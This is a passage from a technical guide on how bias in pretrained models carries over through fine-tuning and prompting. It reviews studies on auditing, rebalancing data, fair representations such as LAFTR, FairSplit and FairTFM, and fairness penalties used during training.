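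They also found that an ordinary ImageNet model had biases nobody had planted. For example, the model associates chain-like patterns with its "chainlink fence" class. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, none of them fences. When they laid a chain pattern over the test images, the fine-tuned model's predictions shifted heavily towards one class, while a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was hardly affected. The unaltered test images would not have exposed this bias. An audit therefore needs test cases that contain the suspect feature, even if that feature is rare in the target data.

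### When the target data overwrites the source

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) examines when fine-tuning removes a bias. The researchers trained one source model to classify gender in CelebA, which gave it strongly gendered features. Three control models learned to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces instead. The researchers then fine-tuned all layers of each model to recognise 11 other attributes, with 1,024 images per attribute, and measured the difference in false positive rate between women and men.

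For seven attributes, the gendered source model led to no more bias than the most biased control. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it widened the gap. Wang and Russakovsky examined three possible reasons.

**Correlation.** They measured how closely an attribute goes with gender by the share of women among the people who have it:

correlation level = women with the attribute / (women + men with the attribute)

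In a dataset with equal numbers of women and men, a level of 50% means that gender and the label are not associated. When the level is far from 50%, gender helps the model predict the label in the fine-tuning data, so training is unlikely to remove gendered features.

**Salience** is how easily a network learns the attribute compared with gender. To measure it, they trained a model on images where the attribute and gender always coincided, so the model could use either to predict the label, and then tested it on images where the two did not coincide. Eyeglasses are easier to learn than gender, while a slightly open mouth is harder. A model is more likely to rely on gender when the attribute itself is hard to learn.

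The estimated effects of correlation and of low salience relative to gender come from 22 observations, with each attribute used at its natural correlation level and again at 80%. The coefficients were 2.19 for correlation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for low salience (0.27 to 2.34). Both effects are probably real, but the intervals are too wide to say how large the effects are.

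**Sample size.** For two of the affected attributes, the number of fine-tuning images ranged from 16 to about 130,000. With earrings, the gendered and control models reached similar gaps at about 512 images. With bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more closely tied to gender, this took about 4,096. Models trained from scratch had smaller gaps than either, but were less accurate until they had the full dataset.

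Fine-tuning on more data does not always reduce inherited bias. In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky took images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and selected those in which the objects were strong clues to a person's gender. The difference in bias between the gendered and control models was larger after fine-tuning on 10,000 of these images than on 1,000. They suggest the data was so skewed that the model kept benefiting from the gender cue.

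Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers, since they always retrained the whole network. That explanation is consistent with the experiment with random yellow squares, but not with the one on age and gender, where the bias survived retraining of every layer on 10,000 balanced faces. The source task may also matter. Salman and colleagues' source model had already learned to use gender as a clue to age, and the target task was again to predict age. Wang and Russakovsky's model had learned to recognise gender and then had to learn a new label. Neither paper tested whether this difference explains the results.

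### Debiasing a language model before fine-tuning

If bias in the source model carries over, removing it once might help every later user. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) with RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text. They fine-tuned it on one task with a method that reduces bias, then replaced the final classifier and fine-tuned the model on another dataset without any such method.

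One bias they studied was the tendency of hate speech detectors to flag harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. They trained the detectors on posts from Gab and Stormfront, first one site and then the other. To measure this bias, they took the difference between each group term's false positive rate and the overall rate on 77,000 template sentences, then added up the differences.

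| Training before the final task | Disparity, final task Gab | Disparity, final task Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| The other site's posts, no debiasing | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| The other site's posts, with debiasing | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| None, but debiasing during the final task | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Extra training on a related task produced most of the improvement, even without debiasing. Debiasing during that training added less than the variation between runs. Without the second row, a reader might credit debiasing with the whole reduction. Debiasing during the final task worked much better.

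The evidence of a benefit was clearer when both stages used posts from the same site, where debiasing lowered the disparity from 17.7 to 10.0. It also helped a toxic-post detector avoid wrongly flagging African American English, which debiasing during the final task failed to do. When the task was matching pronouns to people, debiasing only partly offset a bias that the intermediate training had introduced, so the final model was still more biased than one fine-tuned directly.

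Jin and colleagues expected freezing the debiased layers to preserve the benefit. It did in the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, but in two other transfers the frozen models were more biased than fully fine-tuned ones. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on simple but misleading cues.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, got a more discouraging result by editing RoBERTa's word vectors directly. They estimated the directions in these vectors that carry a bias and subtracted them, then fine-tuned the model to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed.

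The edit reduced the measured bias in the source model but had almost no effect on bias after fine-tuning. At every strength tried, the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". In the from-scratch comparison described above, a version of RoBERTa with no earlier training had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations (correlation 0.93), which suggests that the biographies are the main cause.

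A regression supported that explanation. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates, while a large change in source bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, source bias mattered somewhat more, but the fine-tuning data again had the larger effect.

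These results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, as Steed and colleagues note. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole model on a labelled task close to the final one. Removing a few directions from the word vectors is a much smaller change, and the model can relearn the same associations from words such as "mother" that remain in the biographies.

### Prompting keeps the pattern of bias

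Prompting doesn't change the weights, so it gives the source model's bias more chance to persist. In September 2025, researchers at Apple tested this on four open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and had each model choose the person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations they calculated

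selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation with "he" − rate of choosing it with "she"

They calculated it once from the models' most likely continuation of a plain sentence, and again after turning the sentence into a multiple-choice question. Many earlier studies had used different measures before and after adaptation, so a weak correlation could have come from the change in measure.

The correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 for every model. In a separate question-answering test, it was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

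A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most biased, and in the same direction, but the size of the bias can still change. If prompting halved the selection bias of every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In the largest Llama model, the average size of the bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain multiple-choice prompt, while the correlation was 0.94. An audit should report both the correlation and the average size of the bias.

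Instruction tuning, which further trains a language model to follow requests, had a similar effect. It reduced Mistral's average bias from 40.9% to 34.1% but left the pattern of bias almost intact, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two versions, probably because little of the fine-tuning data concerned gender and occupation.

Prompts designed to reduce bias gave mixed results. The best established method replaces the occupations with neutral placeholders before asking the original question. It cut the smaller Llama model's average bias to 5.7% and its correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed at 0.95 for Mistral and 0.93 for Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the earlier bias causes the later one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

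### No consistent transfer from CLIP

A month earlier, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had reported in *From Global to Local* that bias did not transfer consistently from CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each one to the same language model through a small network. They then trained each combination to caption images and answer questions about them, updating only that network.

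The researchers compared bias before and after this training in 28 ways, using different measures, tasks and sensitive attributes. No correlation was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). When a CLIP model performed better on images of lighter-skinned people, the combined system built from it did not reliably do the same.

Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link, because a rank correlation across ten models has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. Ramos and colleagues do give a reason to expect little transfer. The average similarity between the ten models' representations, measured at the output of the connecting network, rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training. Each connecting network had learned to convert its CLIP model's features into a form that the same language model could use, so the differences between the source models largely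 disappeared.

The Apple and CLIP studies also make different comparisons. Sivakumar and colleagues compare occupations within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compare whole models. If ten models all shared the same stereotypes and kept them after adaptation, the correlation across occupations would be close to 1 in each model, but the correlation across models could still be close to zero because the models would differ only by chance.

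### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of the model changes and how much it can learn about the biased feature from the target data.

| Experiment | What changed | Target data | Effect of source bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues, prompting | No weights | Up to 100 examples in the prompt | Pattern persisted |
| Salman and colleagues, yellow square | Last layer | Squares placed at random | Partly persisted |
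| Salman and colleagues, yellow square | All layers | Squares placed at random | Removed |
| Salman and colleagues, age and gender | All layers | 10,000 balanced faces | Persisted |
| Wang and Russakovsky, face attributes | All layers | 1,024 images | Persisted for 4 of 11 attributes |
| Steed and colleagues, occupations | All layers | Dataset of over 400,000 biographies | Very small |
| Ramos and colleagues, CLIP | Connecting network | Over 558,000 examples | No consistent effect |

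Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, provide more evidence on how the amount of fine-tuning data affects bias transfer. They measured how similar a model's representation of an object, such as a car, was to its representation of the same object with a man or a woman. Their bias transfer score is the rank correlation between these similarities before and after fine-tuning. For five of six vision models, the score was lower after fine-tuning on Open Images, which has over 9 million images, than on COCO, which has about 200,000. One widely used network scored 0.87 with COCO and 0.55 with Open Images. The test images also differed between the two, so dataset size may not be the only reason for the lower scores. A model with a low score may still be biased, because some models picked up new biases from the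 larger dataset.

The CLIP experiment shows that bias doesn't always persist when weights are frozen, because a trained layer placed after them can, given enough examples, change which features affect the output. The age and gender experiment is the hardest to fit to either condition, since all layers changed and the target data was balanced and fairly large. Developers should therefore test for bias even after full fine-tuning on balanced data. A later section covers which weights to update.

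### An audit procedure

1. State the suspected bias as a measurable gap, and measure it in the source model on data that resembles the target. Ramos and colleagues found that the CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole dataset had the highest on images containing guitars. A published bias score may therefore rank source models wrongly for a particular use.
2. Find at least one other source model with similar accuracy and less of this bias. Include a model trained from scratch if there is enough target data to make that meaningful.
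3. Fine-tune every model on the same target data, with the same search over training settings, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Wang and Russakovsky used five.
4. Compare the groups' error rates on held-out target data. Then test cases that separate the group or suspect feature from the label, such as equal numbers of old and young faces of each gender.
5. Repeat the comparison with a quarter and a half of the target data. If the difference between source models shrinks as the data grows, collecting more may be enough.
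6. Check whether each difference is larger than chance would produce.

The last step matters most for small groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that auditors should replace single estimates with hypothesis tests, because a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. With 200 healthy people in each of two groups and a false positive rate of about 0.10, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 0.06, so a measured gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

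| Result of the comparison | Likely source of the gap | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect model is worse than the alternative and the model trained from scratch | The suspect source model | Switch source models, or retrain more layers on rebalanced data |
| All models have a similar gap | The target data | Rebalance the data or add a fairness penalty |
| Both source models are worse than the model trained from scratch | A bias the source models share | Look for a different kind of source model, or rebalance |
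| The models differ only on the specially built test cases | A source bias that ordinary target data hides | Add target examples that contain the feature |

Someone who can only prompt a language model can't train a version from scratch, but they can run the same test cases on several models, with and without the task prompt, and record the size and pattern of the bias.

### Rebalance the fine-tuning data

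The source model's training data is often unavailable or too large to correct. The fine-tuning data is smaller, and the developer controls it. Wang and Russakovsky tested whether changing the fine-tuning data could make up for a biased source model.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned MoCo, a widely used image model, on 1,024 images. Women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in both the fine-tuning and test data. The researchers then raised this share in the fine-tuning data only, in one version by using different images and in the other by reweighting the existing ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. A negative gap means more false positives for men.

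| Women's share of positive fine-tuning images | AUC, new images | False positive rate gap, new images | AUC, reweighting | False positive rate gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Using new images to go from 20% to 30% reduced the gap by 41% without lowering the AUC. Going to 40% almost closed the gap but lowered the AUC by 0.03. Reweighting helped less but requires no further data collection.

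The weight for each group-label cell is the number of images wanted divided by the number available. For example, if 1,024 images show equal numbers of women and men, 40 women and 160 men might have bags under their eyes. For women to make up 30% of those 200 people, the weighted counts would have to be 60 women and 140 men, so the weights are 60 / 40 = 1.5 for the women and 140 / 160 = 0.875 for the men. Weights of about 0.96 for the other women and 1.06 for the other men keep the two genders' totals equal.

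Rebalancing can also help when some kinds of example were rare in the source model's training data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned models to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a set of photographs from homes around the world. They used only 128 images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, whose images come mostly from richer regions. A source model trained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, and one trained on more geographically varied images reached 13.1%. When they raised the Dollar Street share to 20%, adding about 13 Dollar Street images, the ImageNet model reached 21.7%, a larger gain than the more varied source model had given.

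Rebalancing the fine-tuning data has failed elsewhere. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she" examples, but the pattern of gaps in the fine-tuned RoBERTa hardly changed. The gaps before and after had a correlation of 0.94. Even with equal counts, women and men in the same job may describe their work differently, so the model can still learn to recognise one group's descriptions better. Even in images, Wang and Russakovsky found a less regular pattern on COCO than on CelebA, and with only 128 CelebA images they needed larger changes to the correlation in the fine-tuning data to reduce the gap.

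Developers therefore have to find the right proportions by experiment. They can try several, starting with small changes, and compare accuracy and gaps between groups on validation data that keeps the target population's real proportions. The best proportions may go beyond matching the target population, because the fine-tuning data has to counteract the source model's bias as well as its own.

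## Decide whether a fair representation can serve new tasks

Developers who rebalance fine-tuning data have to do it again for every new task. An organisation that supplies features to many users may prefer to remove group information from the representation once, so that any classifier built on it treats the groups alike. This can work for a known population, but no fixed representation can guarantee parity for every population and task.

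### Training an encoder against an adversary

Madras and colleagues called their 2018 method LAFTR, for "learned adversarially fair and transferable representations". It trains up to four networks together:

- The encoder turns a person's features into the representation.
- The classifier predicts the task label from the representation.
- The decoder reconstructs the original features from the representation and the group.
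- The adversary predicts the group from the representation.

The training objective is

α × classification loss + β × reconstruction loss + γ × adversary's score

where α, β and γ set the balance between accuracy, retained information and fairness. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the adversary stays fixed while the other three networks change to reduce the total. In the other, those three stay fixed while the adversary changes to raise its score. If the adversary can still tell the groups apart, the next update to the encoder weakens the features that made this possible.

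A gradient reversal layer combines the two steps into one. It sits between the encoder and the adversary, passes the representation forward unchanged, and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation. This trains the adversary to predict the group and the encoder to make that prediction harder. The layer comes from domain adaptation, where the adversary predicts the domain instead of the group.

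For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

share of group 0 identified correctly + share of group 1 identified correctly − 1

An adversary that guesses at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Madras and colleagues proved that the best possible adversary scores at least as high as the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on the representation. The proof uses the classifier as an adversary. Suppose a classifier accepts 31% of group 0 and 45% of group 1. An adversary that guesses "group 1" for everyone the classifier accepts, and "group 0" for everyone else, is right for 69% of group 0 and 45% of group 1. It scores 0.69 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.14, which equals the gap. The best adversary must do at least as well. If the best adversary scores 0.05, no classifier built on the representation can have a gap above 0.05.

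The score gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If 95% of the data came from one group, an adversary could reach 95% accuracy by always guessing that group, but its score would be 0.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and its scores among positives and among negatives are added together. The bound then covers the equalized odds gap for that label only, so it doesn't apply to a new task with a new label.

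### LAFTR on ten new tasks

The transfer experiment on health records described earlier therefore tested something the theory did not guarantee. Madras and colleagues set α to zero, which worked better in practice, and trained the encoder only to preserve the records and hide whether a patient was over 70. Without the decoder, the encoder would lose information that the new tasks might need. Only the adversary received the source label, which was based on an index of mortality risk.

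The averages below come from the paper's results for the ten insurance-claim tasks. Each gap is the sum of the two differences in error rates.

| How the representation was trained | Average equalized odds gap |
|---|---|
| No transfer, ordinary network trained on each new task | 0.261 |
| Ordinary network trained on the source label | 0.244 |
| The same, with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.232 |
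| Adversary given only the predictions and labels | 0.249 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 |

The benefit varied widely. On one task the gap fell from 0.419 without transfer to 0.199, but on another it fell only from 0.510 to 0.439. The paper's text gives an average relative improvement of about 20%, but its task-by-task figures imply about 40%. Accuracy fell only slightly more than with the other transferred representations.

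The penalty and the adversary that received only predictions did little for the new tasks because they constrained a single classifier, which the researchers then discarded. The representation the classifier used could still contain information about age. LAFTR removed only some of this information. A separate network predicted the age group with 76.1% accuracy from LAFTR's representation and 78.7% from the ordinary one. Always guessing the larger group would give about 74%.

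### Why no representation is fair for every use

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that the all-purpose fair representation Zemel and colleagues hoped for is impossible. It gives separate results for demographic parity and equalized odds.

Suppose a representation reduces each loan applicant to one bit, z, and half of each group at the current branch has z = 1. Any classifier built on z has a demographic parity gap of zero there. At a new branch, however, 80% of applicants in group 0 and 20% in group 1 have z = 1. A classifier that accepts only applicants with z = 1 has a gap of 0.60 at that branch.

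The general proof extends this to an extreme case. A classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer must accept some kind of person in one group and reject some kind of person in the other. In a population made up only of these two kinds, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is 1. A representation can therefore guarantee demographic parity in every population only if it maps everyone to the same point, which makes it useless.

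Lechner and colleagues' proof depends on a change in which members of each group apply. Their example, with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other in the training set but 80 and 37 applicants at a bank branch, is misleading because a change in group sizes alone leaves the parity gap unchanged. The proof also uses an artificial population, so it rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't show how much parity a model would lose when moved to a real new domain.

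**Equalized odds** can fail on a new task even if the population stays the same. Suppose a representation contains enough information to identify diseases A and B perfectly. Disease A affects 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Disease B affects half of each group and is unrelated to A. Someone whose task is to predict B could use the classifier for A instead. It would flag 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, both among people with B and among people without it. The equalized odds gap for B, measured as the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, would be 0.60.

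The theorem concerns two different tasks on one population, where prevalence differs between groups for at least one task. No representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both.

To see why, note that a representation that allows perfect accuracy on both tasks also allows each perfect classifier to be a classifier for the other task. If both satisfied equalized odds in these swapped roles, the share of people with B who also have A would be equal in the two groups, as would the share of people with A who also have B. The same would hold among people without each disease. When all four combinations of the diseases occur, these shares determine how common each combination is. Both groups would then have the same prevalence of A and of B, which contradicts the starting assumption. (The theorem should also exclude tasks whose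 labels are exact opposites. One bit can serve both of these without any equalized odds gap, even if prevalence differs.)

### What the user of the representation intends

The impossibility results concern the requirement that every possible classifier be fair, including one that a user designs to discriminate. Lechner and colleagues distinguish this requirement from two weaker ones.

| User | What the representation must ensure | Effect of adding a feature |
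|---|---|---|
| Malicious: aims to discriminate | Every classifier is fair | Never makes discrimination harder |
| Accuracy-driven: ignores fairness | Every classifier with the lowest possible error is fair | Can help or harm |
| Fairness-driven: wants both | At least one accurate classifier is fair | Never makes fairness harder |

In the disease example, a user who aims for accuracy would predict B perfectly and so have no equalized odds gap. The theorem therefore matters more to a company that sells its representation to strangers than to a hospital that reuses its own.

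Users who optimize for accuracy can still cause unfairness when perfect prediction is impossible. Lechner and colleagues construct a case with twelve people in which the best classifier makes one false positive in each group, so the groups' error rates match. Adding a feature unrelated to group or label lets the classifier correct only one of these errors, which makes it more accurate but leaves the groups with different error rates.

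They also prove that two sets of features can each be safe alone but allow complete discrimination together. For example, one feature could be a coin flip and another the same flip, reversed for one group. Neither alone contains information about the group, but comparing them reveals it. A supplier's test of a representation therefore doesn't show that it stays fair after a customer adds columns.

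### Guarantees for tasks that the representation predicts well

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, showed what a data owner can guarantee without knowing the users' tasks. Their result depends on two quantities. Let G be the best adversary's score for predicting the group, and let T be the best possible score, calculated in the same way, for predicting the task label. They proved that

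gap ≤ C × max(G, 1 − T)

for seven measures of unfairness, including the demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps. C depends on the measure, the group sizes and each group's prevalence. The guarantee is strong when the representation says little about the group but a lot about the label.

A low G alone doesn't guarantee equalized odds. Suppose again that half of each group has z = 1, so G is zero. The qualified people are those with z = 1 in group 0 and those with z = 0 in group 1. A classifier that accepts z = 1 then accepts every qualified person in group 0 and none in group 1. If the groups are the same size, z doesn't help predict who is qualified across the whole population, so T is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

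Shen and colleagues argue that this matters less in practice, because users are unlikely to deploy a classifier that can't predict the label. That is a reasonable assumption about users who want accuracy, but it offers no protection against malicious ones.

If prevalence differs between groups, G cannot be zero when T is 1. A perfect classifier's acceptance rate in each group equals the prevalence in that group, so a representation that allows perfect prediction of disease A has a G of at least 0.30. Shen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result for demographic parity by keeping the population fixed. For equalized odds, they don't require exact fairness, and they limit the guarantee to tasks that the representation predicts well.

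They trained representations on tabular data, images and faces without using the labels of the later tasks. Predictions on those tasks became fairer, and every bound they calculated held. But checking T for a new task requires labels, and someone who has both labels and group records can measure the gap directly.

### High-confidence guarantees for a fixed population

An adversary's score on the training data can understate unfairness for new people. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) addresses this with a held-out test. The user chooses a maximum demographic parity gap and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The paper's method, FRG, trains a representation on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence bound on the gap. If the bound exceeds the user's maximum, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It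 doesn't keep testing new candidates on the same held-out data, since one might eventually pass by luck.

The guarantee covers every later task and classifier, but only if all tasks share the same joint distribution of inputs and groups. It therefore doesn't cover the arbitrary population changes allowed in Lechner and colleagues' demographic parity result. It doesn't contradict their equalized odds theorem, because that theorem concerns a different fairness criterion.

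The 2023 version bounded the gap through mutual information, which measures how much the representation reveals about the group. The resulting limit was far too strict: on census data, a permitted gap of 0.20 required mutual information below about 0.0044. FRG kept the actual gap near zero, but income predictions became less accurate. The researchers then relaxed the limit using estimates of how loose the bound was. In tests with a permitted gap of 0.08, the relaxed version exceeded that gap in at most 10% of runs, but it no longer had a formal guarantee.

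Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced mutual information with a separately trained adversary in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. Suppose that on held-out data the adversary predicts "group 1" for 30% of 2,000 people in group 1 and 26% of 2,000 people in group 0. The measured gap is 0.04, and its 95% confidence interval extends up to about 0.07, so the representation would pass a limit of 0.08 but fail a limit of 0.05.

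In tests on three datasets, each with two or three tasks, each of six other methods either exceeded the permitted gap in at least 10% of runs or predicted less accurately than the new version. The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which training can only approximate. If a customer trains a stronger network, the true worst-case gap may exceed the certified limit.

### FairSplit: from cheekbones to age

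In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues tested transfer in October 2026 without an adversary. Their method divides the dimensions of a representation into a "Fair Space", which the classifier uses, and a "Sensitive Space", which it doesn't. A penalty reduces the Fair Space's statistical dependence on the group, and another term increases the Sensitive Space's dependence on it. A dimension goes to the Fair Space if its values vary less within label classes than within groups.

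The researchers started from three frozen image models and added a small trainable network on top. They trained this network on CelebA to recognise high cheekbones, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Then they kept the Fair Space fixed and trained a new linear classifier on it, without gender labels, to predict whether a person was young. Average precision summarises how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives. Gaps are in percentage points, and the equalized odds gap is a sum.

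| Frozen model | Average precision, ordinary → FairSplit | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.5 → 93.1 | 21.4 → 9.1 | 23.6 → 4.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 96.6 → 93.6 | 23.4 → 12.2 | 29.4 → 8.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 95.2 → 90.9 | 23.5 → 9.1 | 35.3 → 7.1 |

Both gaps fell by roughly half or more on all three models, while average precision dropped by 3.0 to 4.3 points. This shows that a fair representation can transfer between related tasks on modern image models. However, both tasks used the same collection of photographs, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a different population.

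The method's theoretical bound covers only linear classifiers, and a non-linear one can still recover gender from the Fair Space. In tests on CLIP ViT-L/14 across four tasks, a linear classifier recovered gender with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in the two groups) of 50% to 64%, while a small non-linear network reached 89% to 97%. A malicious user of these representations could therefore create a demographic parity gap of 0.78 to 0.94 (twice the network's balanced accuracy minus 1).

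Non-linear classifiers trained only for accuracy did not fully exploit this. When Shkabrii and colleagues used one to predict attractiveness in CelebA, FairSplit still reduced the demographic parity gap from 53.7 to 23.1 points, compared with 18.3 for a linear classifier.

Training the Fair Space requires group labels. On the attractiveness task, the gap rose from 18.3 to 28.0 points when 30% of the gender labels were missing, and mislabelling 30% eliminated the benefit. In another experiment, the researchers varied only the difference in prevalence between women and men. As that difference grew from 5 to 45 points, the loss of average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points, which fits the trade-off that Shen and colleagues derived.

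### FairTFM: a new representation for each table

A tabular foundation model makes predictions for a new table without further training. It receives labelled rows as examples, along with the rows to predict. In August 2026, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, by Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, introduced FairTFM, a small model of this kind with group fairness built into its pretraining.

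The model was pretrained on synthetic tables. In each table, a randomly chosen column served as the sensitive attribute, divided into categories if it was numerical. One part of the model predicted the label, and another predicted the sensitive attribute through a gradient reversal layer. A weight, λ, set the strength of the fairness term. After pretraining, a bank can mark gender as the sensitive attribute in its example rows, and the model reduces its reliance on gender and related columns. The rows to be predicted don't need to record group membership.

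Tests of FairTFM covered 120 tasks from American census surveys, spanning five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight states. Its fairness gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of TabPFNv2.5, the strongest ordinary model of this kind in the tests, and its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. The two models differ in more than fairness training, so that training may not explain the whole difference. FairTFM was also fairer throughout training than an ordinary model with the same design and training data. Results were similar on twelve more tasks from six other datasets.

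Kenfack and colleagues tested whether the representation still revealed the sensitive attribute by training classifiers to predict the attribute from it. On income data from Alabama, these classifiers had an AUC of 0.783 with the raw columns and 0.542 with FairTFM's representation at λ = 25, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, but this was at λ = 0.7, a much weaker setting. Because the settings differ, these results don't show that one model can hide the group almost completely and keep nearly all the useful information.

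A central premise of the impossibility results is that the supplier fixes the representation before knowing the task or population. FairTFM avoids this by computing a new representation from each user's labelled examples and chosen sensitive attribute. It may therefore adapt, but it has no formal guarantee. Kenfack and colleagues also warn that synthetic tables may miss patterns in real demographic data, and that they tested only a small model. When age was the sensitive attribute, conventional models trained with fairness constraints achieved better trade-offs than FairTFM on equalized odds and equal opportunity.

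### Test the representation on target data

A developer who has inputs from the target domain with recorded group membership can check a representation for demographic parity before collecting any task labels. They can train a strong non-linear classifier to predict the group from the representation and any columns that users will add. If its balanced accuracy on held-out target data is 0.56, a classifier using the same inputs could have a demographic parity gap of 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. A better group classifier might reveal a larger possible gap, so it makes sense to try several and report a confidence interval.

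| Planned use | What to rely on |
|---|---|
| New tasks, same population, demographic parity | A low adversary score on held-out data |
| New population, demographic parity | The same test, repeated on target data |
| New task, equalized odds | Error rates measured on labelled target data |
| Untrusted users who may add features | No guarantee from the representation alone |

If the task and its labels are already known, a representation that hides group membership from every possible classifier may sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary protection. The developer can instead apply a fairness constraint to the one classifier that will be used.

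## Add a fairness penalty when fine-tuning

If the target data include both labels and group records, a developer can make fairness part of fine-tuning. Training then minimises

task loss + λ × gap

where the task loss measures prediction error, the gap is a difference between groups, and λ sets how strongly training works to reduce it. The finished model doesn't need to know anyone's group, unlike a method that sets a separate threshold for each group.

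A fairness penalty usually compares the model's scores across groups instead of its decisions, because a gap in acceptance rates has no useful gradient for training to follow. Most small changes to the weights move nobody across the decision threshold, so the gap stays constant and then jumps.

### Measure the gap in scores

The simplest penalty is the difference in mean scores,

|s̄₀ − s̄₁|

where s̄₀ and s̄₁ are the two groups' average scores. Another common penalty is the size of the covariance between score and group:

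average of (a − ā) × s

Here s is a person's score, a is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and ā is the average of a. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed that the covariance is proportional to the difference between the two groups' mean scores. If group 1 makes up a share w of the data, the covariance is that difference multiplied by w × (1 − w), which is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.09 when group 1 is a 10% minority. With the covariance form, λ must therefore be about 2.8 times as large for the 10% minority as for equal groups to have the same effect.

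Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distribution of scores. It uses a kernel, a function that is close to 1 for two similar scores and close to 0 for two distant ones:

MMD² = average kernel within group 0 + average kernel within group 1 − 2 × average kernel between groups

Suppose half of group 0 scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9, while everyone in group 1 scores 0.5. The means are equal, so the first two penalties are zero, but at a threshold of 0.6 the model accepts half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2, MMD² is about 1.23, so this penalty detects the difference, but it also requires tuning the kernel width.

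The penalty can also use other distances between distributions. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) list several in *Fairness Through Matching*, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap in acceptance rates between groups at any threshold. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) proposes another distance and argues that it gives a tighter bound than MMD or the difference in means when scores are normally distributed.

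### Restrict the penalty to one label

All these penalties target demographic parity when the developer computes them over everyone. For equal opportunity, the developer computes the same penalty only over people whose true label is positive. For equalized odds, the developer computes it separately for people with positive and negative true labels, then adds the two results.

The denominator of each average must be the number of people in that group with that label. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this denominator, although it averages the logarithms of the scores. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) both print a formula that divides by the size of the whole group instead. This multiplies each group's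 false negative rate by its prevalence, so when prevalence differs between groups, reducing the penalty can widen the gap in false negative rates.

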